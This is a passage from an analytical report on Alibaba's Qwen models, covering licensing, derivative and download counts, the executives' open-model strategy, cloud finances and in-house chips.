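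The licence is less of a departure from Apache 2.0 than Forkast suggests, because Alibaba had never released a Max model under Apache 2.0 and its largest open models of 2023 and 2024 also had restrictions. The bigger change is that the threshold for having to ask for permission, which used to apply to any commercial product with enough users, now applies to companies that compete with Alibaba's cloud service and work apps.

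Large hosts also have alternatives. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu have released models of 700B to 1.65T parameters under the MIT licence, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises an August report by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20B parameters that had appeared there in 2026, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT.

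### Counting derivative models

In August 2026 Alibaba said that people had made over 300,000 models from Qwen, while Hugging Face counted 151,448. The two companies use different definitions, so both figures can be right.

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 Qwen derivatives, and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Someone who uploads a model to the site can name the model it came from in a "base model" field and state whether theirs is a further-trained version, a compressed copy, a merger of several models or an adapter (a small add-on file). The site uses these entries to build a family tree. Counting by tag picks up models whose makers left the field blank, but it can also include models that share Qwen's architecture and none of its weights.

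| Date | Alibaba's figure | Hugging Face's narrower figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 170,000 | – |
| Early 2026 | Over 200,000 | Over 113,000 |
| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | 151,448 |
| November 2026 | – | Over 170,000 |

The November figure comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Comparing it with Alibaba's figure for September 2025 would wrongly suggest that growth had stopped for 14 months.

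Different definitions probably account for most of the gap in August. In the spring, Hugging Face's looser count was about 1.8 times its narrower one. At the same ratio, 151,448 would become about 268,000. Models on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, could make up the rest.

On the narrower count, Qwen is well ahead of its competitors. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* dates Qwen's lead to mid-2025. According to the August report, which Constellation Research quotes, Google had 82,506 derivatives and Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so the growth did not depend on a few big launches.

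The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, including many Qwen models. This suggests that Hugging Face credits a derivative only to the model it was made from directly. If so, its count for Qwen misses some models derived indirectly, through copies such as Unsloth's.

A derivative may also be better known under another company's name. In January 2025 DeepSeek used the output of its reasoning model R1 to train six smaller models, four of which started from Qwen2.5 weights and two from Llama. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so many people who ran "DeepSeek" on a laptop were running a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further.

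The count also gives equal weight to very different amounts of work. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built earlier versions of its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one based on Qwen3-32B. That model required a large amount of regional text and further training. Compressing a model requires no further training, and volunteers often publish many compressed copies of a popular model, each of which can add as much to the total as AI Singapore's model does.

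The number of Qwen derivatives is good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen, but most of those derivatives probably have few users or none. Of all the models on Hugging Face, 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Software that identified itself as an AI agent also created about one in seven of the site's new repositories in September 2026, a figure that includes datasets and apps as well as models.

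### Counting downloads

Hugging Face's August report covers downloads from its own site between January and July 2026. Alibaba's larger figure and an independent count differ in scope from that report and from each other.

| Models | Source of the count | Coverage | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Hugging Face | Its own site, January–July 2026 | 2.045 billion |
| Google | Hugging Face | Its own site, January–July 2026 | 418 million |
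| Meta | Hugging Face | Its own site, January–July 2026 | 227 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | All platforms, total to August 2026 | Over 3 billion |
| Qwen | ATOM Project | Main models only, total to March 2026 | Nearly 1 billion |

Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Qwen reached 3 billion downloads "in the past six months". The six-month period is probably a mistake, because *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total that includes platforms such as ModelScope. Even if the total is cumulative, about two thirds of all Qwen downloads would have come from Hugging Face in seven months of 2026.

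*The ATOM Report* (2026) gives an independent count of downloads for about 1,500 main models. Its total for Qwen is lower because it covers fewer models and stops in March. It also shows Chinese models ahead of American ones in cumulative downloads. They had taken the lead by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead in March 2026.

Download totals can vary greatly with the counting method. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 and counts 2.2 billion downloads. Hugging Face's August report counts almost as many for Qwen alone in seven months. Growth can hardly explain the difference, so the two probably define a download differently. Rankings within one count are therefore more reliable than comparisons between counts.

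Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Companies often run automatic tests that download the model again each time, and servers may do the same whenever they start. A test that runs 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads a year but no new users. Hugging Face notes that such systems inflate the figures for small models in particular.

Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The old model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, three quarters of the figure for the entire Qwen family. It had 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 downloads, while Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had about one for every 60.

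Qwen benefits from this because Alibaba publishes so many small sizes. Downloads of GGUF files, compressed versions for running on ordinary computers, are better evidence that people run the models themselves. Qwen's GGUF versions get about 39.6 million downloads a month, almost twice as many as Google's Gemma and over five times as many as Llama. Qwen also has 1.8 times as many derivatives as Google. Both leads over Google are clear, but much smaller than Qwen's lead in total downloads, where it has almost five times as many.

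Download counts can also miss users. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules and notices, had a search tool that used Qwen until the government withdrew the tool. If the tool ran on downloaded weights, a single download could have served every visitor. Withdrawing it would not have lowered Qwen's total, because download counts do not fall when someone stops using a model.

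## What Eddie Wu and Joe Tsai say about strategy

Alibaba gives away most of the Qwen models that people download, so it has to earn back what it spends on them elsewhere. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba Group and its cloud arm, and Joe Tsai, the group's co-founder and chairman, have both explained how. Wu talks mostly about where AI is heading and how much computing it will need, while Tsai talks mostly about why giving models away is good for business.

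### Wu's path to superintelligence

On 20 February 2025 Wu told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba surges as comeback for Jack Ma’s empire takes hold* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with human-like abilities across most kinds of thinking. On the same call Wu admitted that nobody yet knew how companies would make money from such models. Later that month Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten.

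Wu set out the full vision on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* provides an English text of the speech. Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence, which would surpass people and improve itself, and divided the path to it into three stages. In the first, AI learns from text that people have written. In the second, which Wu said the industry had reached in 2025, AI acts for people by using tools and writing code. In the third, it improves itself.

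The third stage requires AI to learn from raw data about the physical world instead of people's summaries of it, and to be able to run its own training. Wu gave the example of a carmaker that plans next year's model from customer surveys. He argued that an AI with direct access to data from the cars could design a much better car.

Wu then made two business forecasts. The first was that large models would become the next operating system, the layer through which people use software and computing power. The second was that a "super AI cloud" would become the next computer, with perhaps only five or six companies in the world able to run one. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Wu repeated the second forecast in Wuzhen that November.

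Qwen was meant to become the "Android" of the AI era. Google gives away the core of Android and earns money from the services around it. Wu said open models would create far more value than closed ones, and Alibaba (2025) quoted him as being "committed to open-sourcing Qwen".

At the same conference, however, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, which it sold only as a service. (Geopolitechs' introduction to the speech wrongly calls it open-source.) Wu had described renting a model through the provider's servers as "only a primitive stage", partly because it does too little for privacy and long-term memory. The Android comparison is consistent with having some closed products, since Google keeps many of its own apps closed. Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed is harder to reconcile with the claim that open models are worth more.

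Wu did not mention misuse, accidents or loss of control in the speech. He did ask how people would live alongside a superintelligence, but answered "We are optimistic about the future" and went on to how much more programmers could get done. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) calls the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company, and notes that China has no well-known counterpart to the Western figures who warn about its dangers. Wu should have said more about safety because he was predicting machines that surpass people and rewrite themselves, even though a conference speech need not cover everything a company thinks on the subject.

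Wu spoke at Apsara again on 22 September 2026 and described intelligence as a commodity that machines will supply on a huge scale. Alibaba (2026) quotes him as saying that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people, and could eventually do 1,000 times as much as people. That would be an increase of about 33,000 times (1,000 / 0.03). It is unclear how to measure an amount of thinking, so the 3% is better taken as an illustration than as an estimate.

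According to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026), Wu compared today's coding assistants to the electric light. Edison's 1882 power station mostly replaced oil lamps and candles, and the washing machine and air conditioner came later. Wu said the typical products of the new era also had yet to appear. He announced plans to train models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters and to expand Alibaba Cloud's data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032.

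Alibaba also reported an early form of the self-improvement that Wu had placed in the third stage. Over more than a month, Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 rounds of looking for its own weaknesses, building training data, designing experiments and diagnosing errors. Its score on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use rose from 40 to 45. The team combined this with other training methods, so self-improvement may account for only part of the gain.

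*为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports Wu's view, from the 2026 speech, that AI should align with human culture, taste and values. But Wu was discussing how models understand sounds, images and facial expressions, not how people keep control of the models.

Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Qwen's language models, was more direct about risk at a panel in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. *数智新侠影* (陈, 2026) describes the panel, where Liu said that a developer cannot recall published weights to repair a flaw, and that outsiders can easily get around a model's built-in safeguards. Liu also argued that open weights let researchers everywhere look for weaknesses, and that restrictions on the models themselves need support from laws and industry rules.

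### Tsai's case for free models

Tsai has made the business case more plainly than Wu. He gave the first part at CNBC's Converge Live forum in Singapore in March 2025, as Alizila's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI* recounts, and the second at the World Government Summit in Dubai in early February 2026. The argument has three steps:

1. If a good model is free, small firms and individuals can build on it, so more applications appear.
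2. Those applications need computing power, both to adapt the model and to run it.
3. Alibaba sells computing power.

In Dubai, Tsai said that companies that only develop models struggle to earn anything from free ones. He contrasted them with companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own cloud businesses. "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business," he said, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026).

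The weak point is between the second and third steps. Someone who downloads Qwen can run it on a laptop or rent a server from Amazon. Alibaba's gain from publishing a model is roughly

gain = s × D − L

where D is the profit that all providers together make on the extra computing, s is Alibaba's share of it, and L is the profit Alibaba gives up by not selling access to the model. Suppose a free model creates 10 billion yuan of profit on computing and Alibaba gets a fifth. Publishing then pays only if Alibaba could have earned less than 2 billion by keeping the model closed.

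This helps explain why a company might accept Tsai's argument and still keep some models closed. L is probably largest for the strongest model, because customers will pay most for it. The argument works best for small models, which earn little themselves but attract developers. A licence that requires large hosts to pay, like Qwen3.8-Max's, recovers some of the profit that would otherwise go to other clouds.

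Tsai also said in Singapore that the contest between open and closed models matters more than the one between countries. He argued that open models let small businesses and individuals innovate, while closed ones concentrate AI in a few dominant companies. This is a fair point about who can use the technology, but it is also convenient for a Chinese company that wants foreign customers, and Alibaba itself sells closed models.

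Wu made AGI the company's first goal, but a month later Tsai said that nobody could define it properly without first knowing the limits of human intelligence. Tsai stressed AI's value in helping people do their jobs. He estimated that the market would be worth $10 trillion if AI improved just 20% of the world's labour.

### A forecast that suits the forecaster

Wu predicts that the world will need vastly more computing from a handful of clouds, and Alibaba hopes its own will be one of them. 网易's commentary on the second Apsara speech, *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), argues that the forecast is also Alibaba's reason to keep investing in infrastructure, on the assumption that whoever produces and delivers tokens will benefit first if intelligence becomes a commodity.

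钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*, a column published two days after the speech, asks who will use the 20 gigawatts and pay for the electricity and ageing equipment. It cites estimates by Goldman Sachs and others that Alibaba Cloud now has 4 to 6 gigawatts, so it would have to grow to between three and five times its present size to meet the target. Wang Chao, founder of the think tank Wenyuan, thinks that building models, chips and data centres at once makes very heavy demands on a company's resources and technical experience, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026).

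The forecast could be right even though Alibaba has a commercial interest in it. The company has also backed it with a great deal of its own money, which suggests that its managers believe it. The commercial interest matters most for claims that nobody can check, such as the thousandfold growth in machine thinking, and less for claims about customers and revenue, which are easier to test.

### Lin's departure and the 2026 reorganisation

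Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and best-known developer, resigned in March 2026 and later founded an AI start-up with backing from Tencent. Also in March, Alibaba created Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that now includes the Qwen language-model team and the sale of access to models. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, sees the move as a shift from the costly fight for Qwen app users to selling tokens.

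Many developers associated Lin with Qwen's openness, so the resignation raised doubts about whether open releases would continue. Alibaba said that they would, without specifying which models would be open. It has since released more open models, including its first open Max model in August, but it kept Qwen4-Max closed in November.

On an analyst call on 19 November, three days after the launch of Qwen4-Max, Wu was asked whether models or applications would matter more. He replied that the two would develop together. He doubted that an application could keep its users for long without a distinctive, stronger model, and said that applications sharing the same model would be very easy to replace (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*).

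Wu's reported remarks mention neither Qwen4-Max nor open weights, so they do not establish why Alibaba kept that model closed. The remark does show a tension in the strategy. Publishing a model lets thousands of applications use it. That suits Alibaba as a cloud company, because it earns money whichever application wins. But Alibaba also owns the Qwen app, and wants it to have something its competitors lack.

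### What the accounts show

If Tsai is right, Alibaba's cloud should be growing quickly. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) gives results for July to September 2026 that show it is. Profit and loss here exclude interest, tax and certain other items.

| Item | Billion yuan | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud and computing: revenue | 61.0 | Up 53% |
| AI products: revenue (part of the above) | 17.9 | More than doubled |
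| AI cloud and computing: profit | 8.8 | Up 121% |
| AI lab and applications: revenue | 4.4 | Up 51% |
| AI lab and applications: loss | 10.5 | Loss of 3.4 |
| Capital spending, whole group | 50.5 | Up 60% |

Cloud revenue from customers outside Alibaba grew even faster, by 64%. Alibaba attributes this largely to wider use of its AI products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Revenue from those products has more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. The run began in the quarter in which Alibaba released Qwen-7B, which fits Tsai's argument, but this was also the first year after ChatGPT's launch, when demand for AI computing was rising at companies that gave no models away.

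Alibaba does not report how much of the total comes from customers who chose its cloud because of an open Qwen model. The customers Wu listed in November include AI labs, state-owned companies, carmakers, robotics firms and biotechnology companies (中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026)). A lab that rents Alibaba's processors to train its own model adds to the total, as does a company that pays for a closed Max model.

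In September Wu said that supply-chain shortages were limiting how fast Alibaba Cloud could add computing power. If it can already sell nearly everything it installs, free models may let it charge more or choose better customers, but they cannot add much to the amount it sells. So even if open models increase demand a lot, the effect might be hard to see in revenue.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Qwen3.8-Max. According to 北京商报, Liu said at Apsara that within two months of its launch, revenue from its users had grown 8.5-fold compared with the previous model, and token use twelvefold. The free weights did not prevent strong paid sales, but very few customers can run a model of that size on their own hardware. Free weights could reduce paid sales more for a small model that fits on one machine.

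The loss is relevant to Tsai's argument because someone has to pay for the free models. According to Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), the "AI lab and applications" unit combines the model lab with the Qwen consumer business and Qwen's office product. In the September quarter, the unit's loss exceeded the cloud unit's earnings by 1.7 billion yuan, although it had narrowed from 13.9 billion yuan in the previous quarter.

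Alibaba attributes the larger loss to spending on AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app. It would have the app's costs even if it had never published a model, and much of the research also serves its closed models, so giving models away does not account for the whole loss. The figures show that Alibaba's AI spending is not yet paying for itself across these two units, but they don't show whether giving models away improves or worsens the result.

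### Alibaba's own chips and a lower growth forecast

Alibaba needs chips to sell more computing, and it has increasingly turned to T-Head, its own chip company. T-Head's current AI chip is the Zhenwu M890. Its successor, the V900, is three times as powerful, and Alibaba plans to start mass-producing it in early 2027. On the November call, Wu said the Qwen team was already training its next model on T-Head chips. 王 calls this a milestone because Chinese developers had usually trained their models on foreign chips and used Chinese ones only to run them.

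Wu argues that designing chips and models together will lower the cost of computing, as TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports. He expects the chips to be fully capable of training very large models by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He also expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. If this works, Alibaba will keep more of the profit on each unit of computing it sells, which would strengthen the third step of Tsai's argument.

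Wu has since become more cautious. He told analysts that new export controls on computing would affect next year's products, and that he expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the financial year starting in April 2027. 王 reports that this was a cut from 50%. Yicai Global writes that the target "remains" 30% to 45%, but an analyst on the call asked whether Wu was still confident of more than 50%, which suggests that investors had expected more. Wu thinks growth could return to that level in the second half of 2028.

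Export controls apply to chips whether the models running on them are open or closed. At least for Alibaba's own growth, the contest between countries matters more than Tsai's remark in Singapore suggested.

Wu kept the long-term target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030, with a profit margin of over 20%. The whole cloud unit now takes in about $37 billion a year at the September quarter's rate. Reaching $100 billion from there requires growth of about 30% a year, the bottom of the new range. Revenue from outside customers would have to grow faster than that, because the $37 billion includes sales to other parts of Alibaba.

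Alibaba's capital spending was more than 244 billion yuan in the six quarters to September 2026. That is 64% of its three-year investment plan in half the time, though the total may include spending outside the plan. Alibaba raised another HK$80 billion by selling shares in August. But in November, two months after announcing the target of 20 gigawatts, Wu said the company might lower its long-term plans for computing capacity.

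Accounts of the call differ on whether the heaviest spending is over. Yicai Global reports that Alibaba is moving past it, while 饶 reports that it will come in 2027 and the first half of 2028. 饶's account fits better with Wu's forecast that cash flow will not turn positive until the second half of 2028. In the September quarter, Alibaba's cash outflows exceeded its inflows by 34.5 billion yuan.
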